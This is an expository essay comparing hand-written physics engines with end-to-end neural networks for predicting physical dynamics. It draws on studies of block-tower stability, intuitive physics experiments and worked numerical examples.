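# Explicit physics engines or end-to-end neural networks: which gives AI the more general grasp of physical dynamics?

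## The claim, the alternatives, and what would count as a general grasp of physics

Robots, self-driving cars, video generators and game-playing programs all deal with objects that move, collide and spill, and they work better if they can predict what those objects will do next. Engineers can give them this ability in two broad ways. They can write the laws of motion into a program that the AI system runs, like those video games have used for decades, or they can train a neural network on a great deal of video, sensor readings or robot experience and let it learn whatever regularities help. Researchers disagree about which approach leads to the more general ability, meaning one that still works on scenes, questions and materials the system wasn't prepared for.

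The idea behind both approaches dates back to at least 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. The AI company World Labs, in *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), complained that the term "world model" is used both for a video model that draws beautiful but impossible flames and for a physics engine that simulates combustion correctly. The terms therefore need to be defined before the two approaches can be compared.

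### State, dynamics and the systems that use them

Picture a mug that someone has shoved across a kitchen table. Its *state* is the set of quantities that fix what happens next: where it is, how fast it is moving, its mass, the friction under it. The *dynamics* is the rule that takes the current state and an action to the next state. In symbols,

x(t+1) = F(x(t), a(t))

where x(t) is the state at step t, a(t) is the action (another push, or nothing) and F is the *transition function*. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes F as a probability distribution over next states, which leaves room for chance; otherwise the idea is the same.

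For the mug, F is short. Let p be its position, v its speed, μ the friction coefficient, g the pull of gravity (9.8 m/s²), a the acceleration a hand adds, and Δt the length of a step. While the mug slides forward,

p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t)Δt

v(t+1) = v(t) + (a(t) − μg)Δt

A *rollout* is a long prediction built from short ones by feeding each output back in as the next input. In a rollout with small steps, μ = 0.2 and no further push, a mug that starts at 1 m/s stops after about 25 cm. If it starts at 2 m/s, it slides about a metre, four times as far.

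A robot receives only *observations*, such as camera pixels, not x(t) itself. A photograph of a mug, for example, does not show how slippery the table is.

A *physics engine* is a program that represents a scene as separate objects, each with named properties such as mass, friction and position, and advances them step by step under written laws. Video games use one to simulate a crate toppling off a ledge. Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2017), in *Mind Games*, contrast this with a common neural-network approach, which packs the whole scene into one long list of numbers and predicts the next list from past statistics.

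A *policy* is a function from what an agent observes to the action it takes. A thermostat's policy, for example, is to turn the heating on below 19 degrees. An *end-to-end network* is a neural network trained as one piece from raw input to final output, with no hand-written stage between. Phone dictation that turns sound straight into text can work this way. A *world model* is any internal model that predicts how an environment will change. It is like a weather forecast, which predicts rain but doesn't decide whether to take an umbrella. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) argue in *From World Models to World Action Models* that a robot's world model is not a controller until something else uses it to choose actions. They count equations and physics simulators as world models, while Zhu keeps the term for learned ones. The wider usage is better for comparing the two camps because it doesn't settle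 the question by definition.

### One body of physics, many questions

The best-known argument for explicit physical knowledge comes from *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016). Its main example is a tower of wooden blocks. People can judge by looking at the tower whether it will fall. Without practice, they can also guess what would happen if someone bumped the table, if some of the blocks were glued together, or if the blocks were made of lead or Styrofoam. Lake and colleagues favour the explanation that people reconstruct the scene mentally, with approximate values for properties such as mass and friction, and simulate what happens next. On this account, people answer a new question by changing a setting in the simulation or reading off a different result, while the physical rules stay the same.

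A network trained to make one judgement has nothing comparable to reuse for others. PhysNet, for example, learned only to judge from an image whether a short stack of blocks would fall, and each variation on that question might require new features or new training.

Lake and colleagues illustrate this with Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo. They discuss a 2015 network that trained on about 924 hours of play and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional who had practiced for about two hours. Successors reached 96% of the professional's score by 2016, so the argument rests on how players handle new goals rather than on the score. A human player who is asked to finish with the lowest possible score, beat a friend by as little as possible, or touch every floe exactly once can simply try. The network had learned which actions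 raise the score, and those goals require different actions.

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) makes the same point about reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial, error and reward. An agent that learns how the world responds to actions separately from what it is supposed to achieve can reuse its knowledge of the dynamics on a new task and needs only a new reward, whereas an agent that learns only which actions earn reward must start learning again when the reward changes.

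That last step is weaker than it was in 2016. Builders now routinely give a policy the goal as an extra input, often as a sentence, and Zhu's definition of a policy includes the task for this reason. One such network can serve many goals without retraining. Lake and colleagues knew of early versions of this approach and replied that adding a task still took substantial training. The remaining disagreement is therefore about goals and questions unlike any in the training set, and it has to be settled by experiment.

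They also conceded, though people who cite them tend to omit it, that physical knowledge could help a game-playing network whether it is implicit in a neural network or more explicit in a simulator. Like Ullman and colleagues, who are agnostic about how people acquire a mental physics engine, they took no position on whether this knowledge must be built in. They doubted that a generic network trained on moving pixels would learn physics in a form that generalizes to new situations. They proposed a simple check. If a network that predicts balls bouncing in a box has learned something like Newtonian mechanics, it should also handle different numbers of balls, other shapes, and boxes of other sizes tilted against gravity.

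Researchers dispute how far people rely on a single body of physical knowledge across situations. Schwettmann, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher (2019), in *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain*, scanned volunteers watching videos of interacting objects. They could decode an object's mass from brain activity across changes of scenario, material and friction, as we would expect if people had a reusable store of physical quantities. But Davis and Marcus (2015), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, note that accuracy varies greatly between tasks even when the physics is identical. People do very badly when asked to draw the path of a pendulum bob after someone cuts the string, but much better when asked to place a bucket to catch it. Smith, in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, concluded from work on this kind of contrast that people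 use different systems of knowledge for different tasks. Davis and Marcus add that people sometimes don't use simulation at all. When the layout of a table meant that a ball had to reach one target before the other, viewers saw the answer sooner than a simulation model predicted.

This makes it doubtful that people reason about physics with a single engine, so the case for explicit physics in AI has to be based on how well engines perform. It doesn't settle which approach a machine should use.

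### The case for learning it

DeepMind researchers answered in a commentary, Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*. They agreed that humanlike intelligence needs rich internal models, and parted company over who should build them. Hand design works where a mature science supplies the parts, and they grant that physics is such a place. Nobody has the equivalent for ice skating or Japanese cuisine. An agent that waits for an engineer to write each domain will be stuck whenever it meets one that no engineer foresaw. (Peter Battaglia signed both this commentary and *Mind Games*, so the camps are less sealed off than the slogans suggest.)

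The commentary also argues that the small amount of data a hand-built model needs understates what went into it, because its designer drew on a lifetime of experience, which is another kind of pretraining. It further argues that a model's value lies in supporting good behaviour, so the model should be as detailed as the agent's tasks require, and learning can find that level of detail where a textbook may not.

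In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built in what they knew, which helped for a while, but progress flattened and a general method that could use far more computation overtook their systems. Sutton lists space and objects among the things researchers should stop building in, which comes close to describing a physics engine.

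The historical record is strong, but it applies to physics less directly than it seems to. The champion chess and Go programs dropped human strategy but kept the rules as hand-written dynamics. Their searches repeatedly applied an exact transition function to find the position each move would produce. Speech and vision are better precedents for learning everything, though they involve recognizing things rather than predicting what an action will do.

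Perception is a more serious problem for engines. Davis and Marcus describe an engine as computing the complete state of the world a moment from now from its complete present state. A robot looking into a sink doesn't have that complete present state. Sampling many possible starting states helps with small uncertainties, but a person or another system still has to identify the objects. For real scenes, according to Zhang and colleagues, the usual procedure is to reconstruct the scene in 3D, replay recorded interactions in the simulator, and adjust the physical parameters until simulated and real motion agree. Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) argue for explicit physical structure in *Physically Viable World Models*, but even they acknowledge that simulators that can be fitted to data shift the difficulty to representing the scene, estimating its parameters and choosing the right model.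 Comparisons that give an engine the true positions and a network only pixels therefore make the engine look better than it is.

Networks have this problem too. Thorpe and colleagues keep a simulated scene looking nearly the same while changing properties that can't be measured by sight, such as the density of the blocks that a ball hits. Different physical systems can produce the same pictures, so more video of the same kind won't necessarily teach a network to tell them apart. An engine can't determine density from a picture either, but it has a parameter for density that can be set once a robot has nudged a block to measure it.

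*PH-Dreamer* (2026), which describes a world model built around energy, criticizes both approaches. It argues that adding known laws to a learning agent takes a lot of modelling work and transfers poorly between tasks, while models learned end to end guarantee nothing about energy. The first criticism seems to contradict Lake and colleagues directly, but much of the conflict disappears once we distinguish between kinds of written physics. Equations derived for one robot arm transfer poorly, whereas an engine for rigid objects can handle any arrangement of them, though it cannot simulate bread dough.

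### Predicting or reacting, written or learned

This dispute involves two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether the system predicts dynamics at all or maps observations straight to actions. The second, if it does predict, is whether people wrote the dynamics or the system learned them. Someone can reject hand-written physics and still want an agent that predicts, as Botvinick and colleagues do.

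| Design | Does it predict what happens next? | Source of the dynamics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written engine | Yes, as states | People wrote them | The game program that topples a crate |
| Learned simulator | Yes, as states | Data, with some physical structure built in | A network that takes the positions of billiard balls and predicts the next positions |
| Video world model | Yes, as frames or learned summaries of frames | Data, with no physical laws built in | A network that continues a clip of a rolling ball |
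| Direct policy | No, it outputs an action | No separate dynamics to inspect | A network that turns a camera image into a gripper movement |

A learned simulator differs from a video world model in its *inductive bias*, the assumptions built into a model's design before training. A network designed to represent the world as objects that affect each other in pairs has a strong inductive bias. Some systems combine a physics engine with a *residual model*, a learned or generated addition that supplies what the engine leaves out or gets wrong.

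The line between predicting and reacting is blurrier than the table makes it look. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have a model of its environment encoded in its policy, even if nobody trained it to predict anything. The proof works by interrogation. Offer the agent a choice between two goals it can't pursue together, and its first action shows which one is likelier to succeed; do this with well-chosen pairs and the transition probabilities come out. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, n is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence and δ is its shortfall against the best possible agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

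√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a fifty-fifty transition and an agent that falls 10% short on goals up to 51 sub-goals long, that comes to about 0.1. The theorem assumes a finite, fully observed environment with fixed rules in which every state is reachable. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state. The theorem doesn't cover agents that optimize only for the next step, because their policies need not contain any information about the dynamics.

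This striking result bears more on the first question than on the whole dispute. The recovered model describes the environment in which the agent is already competent, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it stays accurate on a more slippery table. Containing a model is also separate from *controllability*, meaning how reliably a user or planner can set or change something in the model and get the right consequence. Researchers can use a *probe*, a small model trained to read a quantity such as velocity from a network's internal activity, to look for a model, but being able to read a quantity doesn't mean they can change it. An engine with a friction setting provides this control almost automatically.

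An agent can use a physics engine while it acts or only during training. In the first case, it simulates candidate actions, carries out the first step of the best plan, then observes the result and replans. Zhu describes this loop, which engineers call model predictive control. In the second case, a policy practises millions of times in simulation, and the finished robot runs without the engine. If the floor turns out to be wet, the first kind of agent needs a new friction value, whereas the trained policy needs to have practised on slippery floors or learned some way of adapting to them. The trained robot's success is evidence that engines are useful for training, but it is little evidence about whether an agent needs one while it acts.

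### Four tests of generality

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure a general grasp of physics. *世界模型* (2026), a feature in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), reported in December that world models have no equivalent of the standard exams for language models, and that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 102 public benchmarks and found them fragmented. "Generalises" can also mean at least four things, and a system may generalise in one sense but not in another.

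The least demanding test is whether a system can handle new arrangements and new numbers of objects. For example, a system trained on two balls in a square box could be tested on six in an L-shaped one. An explicit engine passes almost by construction, because its law for a collision between two balls doesn't depend on how many others are present. A network can get some of the same benefit from its design. Botvinick and colleagues cite one, built around objects and their relations, that worked with numbers of objects that weren't in its training data.

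Another test is whether the system can answer new questions about the same scene. After judging whether a tower will fall, it might be asked which way the tower will fall, what would happen without the bottom block, or which block must be the heavy one given how the tower fell. Lake and colleagues care about this test most. A network with a single yes-or-no output can't express the other answers. A video model can express many of them as pictures, but someone has to find a way to ask it what the same tower would do if it were made of lead.

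Values beyond the training range are harder for learners. They are the simplest example of *out of distribution* inputs, meaning any that fall outside the range of cases seen in training. Suppose a network was trained on mugs sliding at up to 1 m/s and must now predict how far one will slide at 2 m/s. The right answer is about 102 cm. A network that extrapolated in a straight line from the edge of its data would predict about 77 cm, despite having done very well on every test inside the range. The engine gets the right answer, provided the mug still slides. If the mug catches an edge at that speed and tips over, the sliding law no longer applies and the engine's precise answer is wrong.

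Physics engines are most vulnerable to new materials and mechanisms. Thorpe and colleagues have a simulated robot pour liquid from one glass to another. The liquid behaves like water in one version and like honey in the next, which changes how long the robot should pour. An engine that already models liquids can represent honey with a different viscosity value, which the robot can estimate from a trial pour. But an engine that models only rigid bodies has no viscosity parameter, and fitting can't add one. If a network is trained on enough kitchen video, its training data may well include honey.

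## How a physics engine turns a scene into predictions

A physics engine needs starting values for every object in the scene. A game designer types these in, but a robot has to get them from camera images, usually with a neural network that detects each object and estimates its properties.

### The simulation loop

Once it has these numbers, the engine repeats a short cycle of calculations at every time step.

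A physics engine first adds up the forces on each object, such as gravity and any outside push. Then it looks for collisions. Checking the exact shapes of every pair of objects would be slow, so many engines put a simple box around each object and check whether the boxes overlap. Ullman and colleagues explain that engines also save work by putting motionless objects to "sleep", skipping their updates until something hits them.

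The engine then works out what happens where objects touch. When two objects collide head-on, it calculates an *impulse*, the amount of momentum that one passes to the other:

J = (1 + e)u / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂)

Here u is the speed at which the objects approach each other, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, and e is their elasticity, which runs from 0 for no bounce to 1 for a perfect bounce. Suppose a 3 kg ball rolls at 2 m/s into a 1 kg ball at rest, and e is 0.1. J is then 1.65, so the first ball slows to 1.45 m/s and the second rolls off at 1.65 m/s.

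Stacked blocks are harder to handle because each one needs an upward push just strong enough to stop it sinking into the block below, and the size of that push depends on everything above it. A game engine usually goes through all the contacts several times, adjusting the push at each in turn, and stops after a fixed number of passes even if small errors remain.

Finally, the engine updates each object's velocity and then its position:

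v(t+Δt) = v(t) + (F/m)Δt

x(t+Δt) = x(t) + v(t+Δt)Δt

F is the total force on the object, including contact forces. Engineers call this method *semi-implicit Euler*. Its second line uses the new velocity, which keeps the energy of a simulated spring close to the right value as long as the steps are short. The simplest method uses the old velocity instead, so the spring gains energy at every step and its oscillations keep growing. Semi-implicit Euler is still approximate. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a falling block drops 4.95 m in the first second instead of the correct 4.90 m.

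One run of this loop gives one possible future. Because the starting estimates are uncertain, a system can make many copies of the scene, shift the positions, masses or forces in each slightly at random, run them all, and count the outcomes. This is called *Monte Carlo simulation*. If a tower falls in 160 of 1,000 copies, the estimated probability that it will fall is 0.16. *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference* (Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that also adds randomness during the run, especially at collisions.

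### Three questions about two blocks

Suppose a block sits on an identical one, and each is 1 unit wide. A vision system estimates that the top block's centre is 0.4 to the right of the bottom block's centre, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The top block tips over if its centre of mass is beyond the bottom block's edge, so it falls if the true offset is more than 0.5. That is one standard deviation above the estimate, so the probability of a fall is about 0.16.

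Now someone places a small weight, as heavy as the top block, on that block's overhanging edge. The edge is 0.9 from the centre of the bottom block, so the combined centre of mass of the top block and the weight is halfway between 0.4 and 0.9, at 0.65. The top block and the weight now tip over if the block's true offset is more than 0.25, and the probability of tipping rises to about 0.93. The system made this new prediction without retraining, by adding one object to the scene and running the same engine again.

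If someone removes the weight and glues the blocks together, they move as a single object with its centre of mass at 0.2. It would topple only if the offset were more than 1, in which case the blocks wouldn't overlap at all, so the probability of toppling is practically zero.

These answers depend on the input estimates. If the vision system's standard deviation were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the answer to the first question would nearly double to 0.31.

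### Comparing a noisy engine with people

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, tested whether people's judgments resemble the output of such a system. They used the Open Dynamics Engine, an existing program for simulating rigid objects. Their model had no vision system, so they gave it the true positions of the blocks and added random noise to represent the limits of human perception.

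In the first experiment, 13 people looked at 60 towers of ten blocks and rated how likely each was to fall. The model matched them best when its position noise was 20% of a block's shorter side and it also included random forces about as strong as a light tap. Its predictions then correlated at 0.92 with people's average ratings. Without noise, the engine calculated what each tower would really do, and the correlation was only 0.64. People were right about 66% of the time. One delicately balanced tower would have stayed up, but people rated it among the least stable. The noisy model made the same mistake because almost any small shift in the blocks brought the tower down.

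Battaglia and colleagues then changed the question while keeping the engine and most of its settings. In two experiments, some blocks were ten times as heavy as others, and their colour showed which were heavier. In the last experiment, people imagined someone bumping a table and judged whether more red or more yellow blocks would fall off. Some tables had obstacles along their edges.

| Question | Noisy engine's correlation with people | Comparison model's correlation with people |
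|---|---|---|
| Will the tower fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 (no noise) |
| Which way will it fall? | 0.80 | 0.61 (no noise) |
| Will it fall, with heavy and light blocks? | 0.80 | 0.63 (treats all blocks as equally heavy) |
| Which way, with heavy and light blocks? | 0.78 | 0.41 (treats all blocks as equally heavy) |
| Which colour falls off, if the bump could come from anywhere? | 0.89 | 0.68 (ignores obstacles) |
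| Which colour falls off, if an arrow shows the bump's direction? | 0.86 | 0.64 (ignores obstacles) |

Battaglia and colleagues also tried to predict people's answers without any physics, using visible features of the scene such as the height of the tower. This worked less well in every experiment, even though they fitted the features to each experiment separately. From the variation in people's answers, they estimated that each judgment drew on only three to seven simulations. So few runs give only rough probabilities. With five copies of the two-block stack, for example, there is a 42% chance that the top block doesn't fall in any copy.

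The experiments are good evidence that one engine can answer many questions about a scene, but weaker evidence that an engine predicts the real world well, because the table shows how closely the engine's predictions match people's judgments, and people were wrong about a third of the towers.

Wang, Jedoui and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test in *Probabilistic simulation supports generalizable intuitive physics*, using seven kinds of scene, including falling dominoes, rolling objects and containers. People watched 450 milliseconds of video and judged whether one object would touch a marked area. Wang and colleagues tuned the engine's noise on six kinds of scene and tested it on the seventh. The engine was right 81% of the time, the same as people, and its answers had a correlation of 0.87 with theirs. Tuning it on all seven kinds raised its accuracy only to 83%. The neural networks they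 tested were less accurate than people, and their performance fell further on the kind of scene left out of training.

However, Wang and colleagues point out that the engine received the 3D layout of each scene, while the networks received only pixels. A physics engine also generated the videos, so the answers counted as correct came from a program much like the engine being tested.

### Engines that start from images

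Three systems address the first of those problems by combining an engine with learned vision.

Wu, Yildirim and colleagues (2015) built *Galileo*, which uses a physics engine to estimate objects' properties from their motion. The researchers filmed 150 videos of real objects on a ramp, in 15 materials ranging from dough to porcelain. Some of the objects slid down and hit a cardboard box or a piece of foam. A tracking program measured the objects' shapes and velocities. Galileo then estimated their masses and friction coefficients, simulated the video with those values, compared the simulated velocities with the measured ones, and adjusted its estimates. It ran 16 separate searches of 75 rounds each, or 1,200 rounds per video.

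Galileo was about as good as people at predicting how far an object would move after a collision and at judging which of two objects was heavier. But it did no better than chance on a task that should have suited a physics engine: watching a video of an object on a 20-degree ramp and predicting whether the same object would slide down a 10-degree ramp. People also performed at chance, and both said "yes" too often.

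An object starts to slide if its friction coefficient is less than the tangent of the slope, which is about 0.18 at 10 degrees. Applying this law still requires a precise friction estimate. Galileo also stored one friction coefficient per object, although many real objects have more friction at rest than when sliding. This simplification might explain its excess of "yes" answers, but Wu and colleagues did not establish the cause.

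In *Learning to See Physics via Visual De-animation*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2017) replaced Galileo's slow search with a neural network that estimates the state of a scene in a single pass, in under 10 milliseconds per image. To train it, they had a graphics program redraw the scene from the network's estimates and adjusted the network to make the redrawn image match the original. For block towers, they also adjusted it so that the simulation correctly predicted whether each tower would stand or fall.

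They tested this system on photographs of real towers of two to four blocks. It judged stability correctly 75% of the time, compared with 68% for PhysNet, 70% for a general image-recognition network and 64% for people. They then repeated the test after training on towers of only two and four blocks. On three-block towers, their system scored 76% and the two networks scored 68% and 67%. This lead is weak evidence that the engine generalises better, because PhysNet had scored only 66% on three-block towers even when its training included them. Leaving them out did not lower its score, perhaps because three is between two and four.

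The engine's clearer advantage was that it could answer a wider range of questions. Wu and colleagues could apply a force to a stable tower in the simulation and see what happened, or search for a force that would hold up an unstable one. They showed examples but didn't measure how often the answers were right.

ADEPT, the third system, detects physically impossible events, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. Its vision network represents every object as a rough ellipsoid and every screen as a thin box (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019, *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*). ADEPT keeps many possible versions of the scene, simulates each one forward with a noisy physics engine, and gives more weight to the versions that match the next frame. If that frame is very unlikely under every version, ADEPT reports high surprise.

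If a physics engine treats an event as impossible, none of its versions of the scene will include that event, and the system can lose track of what is there if the event then occurs. ADEPT therefore allows a small chance that an object will appear, vanish or change its velocity without a physical cause.

Smith, Mei and colleagues tested ADEPT on eight kinds of impossible event based on experiments with infants. Each impossible video had matching videos in which nothing impossible happened, and all the objects were new to ADEPT. The model passed if its surprise score was higher for the impossible video. It was the only model to do better than chance on all eight kinds, and it performed about as well as people on six.

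Researchers also tested ADEPT on a separate set of videos with different textures and movements, retraining its vision network but leaving the physics alone. ADEPT ranked 73% of the pairs correctly, compared with 65% for the best of the other networks. Because the two parts are separate, engineers can leave the physics as it is when only the appearance of the world changes.

### Where the pipeline breaks

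Correct laws of motion couldn't have prevented two of ADEPT's mistakes, because both came from errors about where objects were. In one video, a screen swung down through a solid object. The vision network detected the screen as having stopped partway, so ADEPT inferred that the object was underneath and did not flag the video as surprising. In another, an object ended up on the wrong side of a wall. The vision network located it correctly, but the two sides were so close together that ADEPT treated the difference as a small measurement error.

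Davis and Marcus use cutting as an example of a mechanism missing from physics engines. An ordinary home has about a dozen kinds of cutting tool, and most people know what would happen if they tried to cut firewood with scissors. In 2014, it was hard to find a good model of these processes even in the engineering literature.

Someone must also choose the right model for each object. A weight on a string can be modeled as a point that moves along an arc, but that model is useless if the string tangles, twists or snaps. A more detailed model covers more cases, but it takes longer to run and needs more information. The Open Dynamics Engine, which Battaglia and colleagues used, can't simulate liquids. Other engines can represent them as large numbers of particles, and *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* (2019) suggests that this approach could also work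 for sand and mashed potatoes. Once engineers know which mechanisms are missing, they can add them by hand or with learned corrections.

In a 2007 test that Davis and Marcus cite, all seven physics engines gave obviously wrong answers to some simple problems with solid objects. Better software can fix errors like these, but neither it nor a learned model can remove the sensitivity of collisions to small errors. If pool balls 5.7 cm wide travel a metre between collisions, an error in a ball's direction grows roughly 17-fold each time. An initial error of a hundredth of a degree becomes about 3 degrees after two collisions and more than 50 after three.

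Each extra object adds possible contacts to compute, and each extra copy of the scene repeats all the work. To estimate the two-block probability of 0.16 with a standard error of one percentage point, a system needs about 1,350 copies. Running that many is easy for two blocks but could be far too slow for a robot looking into a full kitchen drawer.

Simulation is sometimes the wrong method. Davis and Marcus describe a closed box full of objects that someone shakes violently. Simulating every collision takes a lot of computation, while the rule that things in a closed container stay there immediately shows that the objects will still be inside. The rule also works when there is too little information for a simulation. People can tell that an eel will stay in a closed tank even if they don't know how eels swim.

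### Whether people simulate

Davis and Marcus raise these problems mainly as evidence that people often reason about physics without simulating it. People also make systematic mistakes about which way a balance beam will tip, and Davis and Marcus report that the perceptual noise in Battaglia's model can't explain these mistakes. A balance beam follows the same laws as a tower of blocks, and so does a gyroscope, whose motion people find hard to believe even while holding one.

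In reply, Smith, Hamrick and colleagues propose that many such errors come from a different mental system. Experiments that find these errors often use abstract diagrams or require explanations, while people do better when predicting what will happen in a realistic scene. This is plausible, but it could excuse any failure unless researchers can say in advance which tasks use which system.

*Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery et al., 2020) reports an error that is harder to explain this way, because people made it while watching moving objects and predicting what would happen next. Sixty people saw the start of a video in which a pink ball fell towards a hole in some grass while a cannonball flew towards the ball. On average, they gave a 37% probability that the pink ball would end up on the grass. When they saw the same scene again, they gave an average probability of 45% that the cannonball would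 hit the pink ball *and* the ball would end up on the grass.

This can't be right, because whenever both things happen, the ball ends up on the grass. A system that runs complete simulations and counts the results can't consistently make this mistake. Further experiments ruled out several explanations based on the wording of the question and found the same effect in different scenes. A follow-up, *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning*, found the effect in some new tasks but not in others.

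Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, argued that people do simulate, but only the objects that seem relevant. A question about where the pink ball will land doesn't mention the cannonball, so people sometimes leave it out. Let H mean that the cannonball hits the ball, G that the ball lands on the grass, and s the probability that a person includes the cannonball. Then

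P(G) = s[P(H)P(G|H) + (1 − P(H))P(G|not H)] + (1 − s)P(G|not H)

To see how this produces the error, suppose that the cannonball has a 60% chance of hitting the ball, and that the ball has an 80% chance of landing on the grass if it is hit and a 10% chance if it isn't. A full simulation gives a 52% chance that the ball lands on the grass and a 48% chance that it is hit and then lands on the grass, which is consistent. But if people simulate the cannonball only half the time when the question doesn't mention it, their average answer for the grass drops to 31%, which is below the 48% for a hit followed by the grass.

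The model also predicts that the error will be largest when the cannonball is heading straight for the ball and the ball is above the hole. Bass and colleagues tested this with 60 people and 15 scenes and found an excellent fit with only one adjustable number, s. This makes the conjunction error much weaker evidence against simulation, but it doesn't show that people were simulating, because the other probabilities in the equation came from people's own ratings. Someone who reached those ratings with rules of thumb could make the same error by forgetting about the cannonball. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023) makes the related point that rules could be about as flexible as simulation if they described physical behaviour common to many situations. People most likely use a mixture of partial simulation and rules, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which they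 will use.

A machine doesn't have to copy that mixture. People have limited memory and attention and seem to run only a handful of simulations per judgment, while a computer can run thousands and keep track of every object. Battaglia and colleagues added noise to their engine because it made the model's mistakes more like people's, but a robot's designer wants as few mistakes as possible. The system that judged photographs of block towers beat people by 11 percentage points, which made it more useful than if it had only matched them.

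Human reasoning can still suggest ways to save computation. *Efficient Partial Simulation*, an earlier version of the work by Bass and colleagues, proposes that AI systems could, like people, simulate only the relevant parts of a scene. Engineers would have to weigh the time this saves against the errors it causes. A robot that left out the cannonball would finish sooner, but it would estimate a 10% chance that the ball lands on the grass when the right answer was 52%.

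## Networks that go straight from image to judgement or action

A physics engine simulates how the scene will unfold each time it runs. An end-to-end network goes from image to answer without that simulation, so any physics it uses has to come from its training.

### What the training rewards

Take a network that receives an image of a block tower and outputs p, the probability that the tower will fall. Each training image comes with an outcome y, which is 1 if the tower fell and 0 if it stood. The *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network was, is usually

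L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For a tower that fell, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. A training program calculates how each weight in the network affected the loss, shifts it slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many thousands of images.

This formula doesn't include mass, gravity or support. Any visual pattern that separates falling towers from standing ones lowers the loss, even if it has nothing to do with why towers fall. Suppose the towers that fall in the training images are always those with a block sticking out by more than half its width. A network can then score perfectly by measuring the biggest overhang. If someone puts a counterweight on the inner end of an overhanging block, the tower stands, but the network still predicts a fall. Researchers call a pattern like this a *shortcut*. It also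 works on new test images from the same source, so exposing it requires changing the scene.

### Two studies of block towers

Facebook's PhysNet was an early test of how much physics a network could learn this way. Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*, used a game engine to simulate 180,000 towers of two, three or four blocks, with varied positions, cameras, lighting and backgrounds. They kept 12,288 for testing and filmed 493 real towers of painted wooden cubes. PhysNet learned to predict whether a tower would fall and which pixels each block would cover up to four seconds later.

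PhysNet was right about 89.1% of the simulated towers and 66.7% of the real ones, where guessing would score 50%. Ten people did worse than PhysNet on the simulated towers and about as well on the real ones. Lerer and colleagues hadn't tried to match the simulated blocks' physical properties to those of the wooden blocks, which may be why PhysNet tended to overestimate how stable the real towers were.

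They also found that networks with the same score on familiar kinds of images can perform differently on unfamiliar ones. They trained two copies of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, and both scored 86.5% on simulated towers. On real towers, the copy that had first learned to recognise everyday objects in photographs scored 69.0%, while the copy that started from scratch scored 59.2%. Learning to predict the blocks' paths seems to have helped PhysNet only in simulation. A network with the same core but without that extra task scored 84.7% on simulated towers and 67.1% on real ones.

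Lerer and colleagues also left some tower heights out of training. After training on two- and three-block towers, PhysNet scored 77.3% on simulated four-block towers, compared with 84.7% when its training included them. After training on two- and four-block towers, it scored 84.5% on three-block towers, compared with 87.9% when its training included those. When the researchers covered part of an image with a grey patch, the predictions changed most if the patch hid a joint that determined whether the tower would stand. This is decent evidence that PhysNet had learned something about how blocks support each other rather than just memorising whole towers.

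Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2016) got a much worse result from a similar test in *A Comparative Evaluation of Approximate Probabilistic Simulation and Deep Neural Networks*. They ran four experiments in which networks, a noisy physics engine and people judged simulated towers.

The researchers began with 1,000 towers of four blocks. Networks trained on 200,000 images were right 90% to 95% of the time, compared with 65.5% for people and 70.3% for the physics engine. But they had set the engine's noise to imitate people. Without noise, the engine scored 94.2%, level with the best network.

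With the training set cut to 1,000 images, the networks scored between 69% and 73%, roughly what people and the noisy engine scored with no training on towers.

The third experiment used carefully balanced towers that look as if they must fall. People and the noisy engine consistently predicted that the most deceptive ones would fall. LeNet, a small network originally designed to read handwritten digits, was right about 93% of them, so it was more accurate than people here but a poor model of their judgement.

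In the last experiment, Zhang, Wu and colleagues took the networks they had trained only on four-block towers and tested them on towers of three and five blocks.

| Accuracy | Three blocks | Four blocks | Five blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 50.5% | 88.5% | 64.0% |
| AlexNet, a larger network | 52.5% | 89.5% | 65.5% |
| AlexNet, first trained on photographs | 51.0% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Noisy engine | 72.0% | 64.0% | 56.0% |
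| People | 76.5% | 68.5% | 59.0% |

All three networks fell to chance on three-block towers, which were the easiest for both people and the engine. PhysNet did much better on a height left out of its training, probably because that training included two other heights. If every training tower has four blocks, a rule that works only for four blocks gets just as low a loss as one that works for any number.

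However, the researchers changed the alignment of the blocks as well as the height of the towers. To keep half the towers stable at each height, they used larger offsets between blocks in shorter towers. A network that had learned how crooked a four-block tower can be before it falls might call nearly every three-block tower unstable, and so score about 50%. This is a guess, because the paper reports only overall accuracy on these towers.

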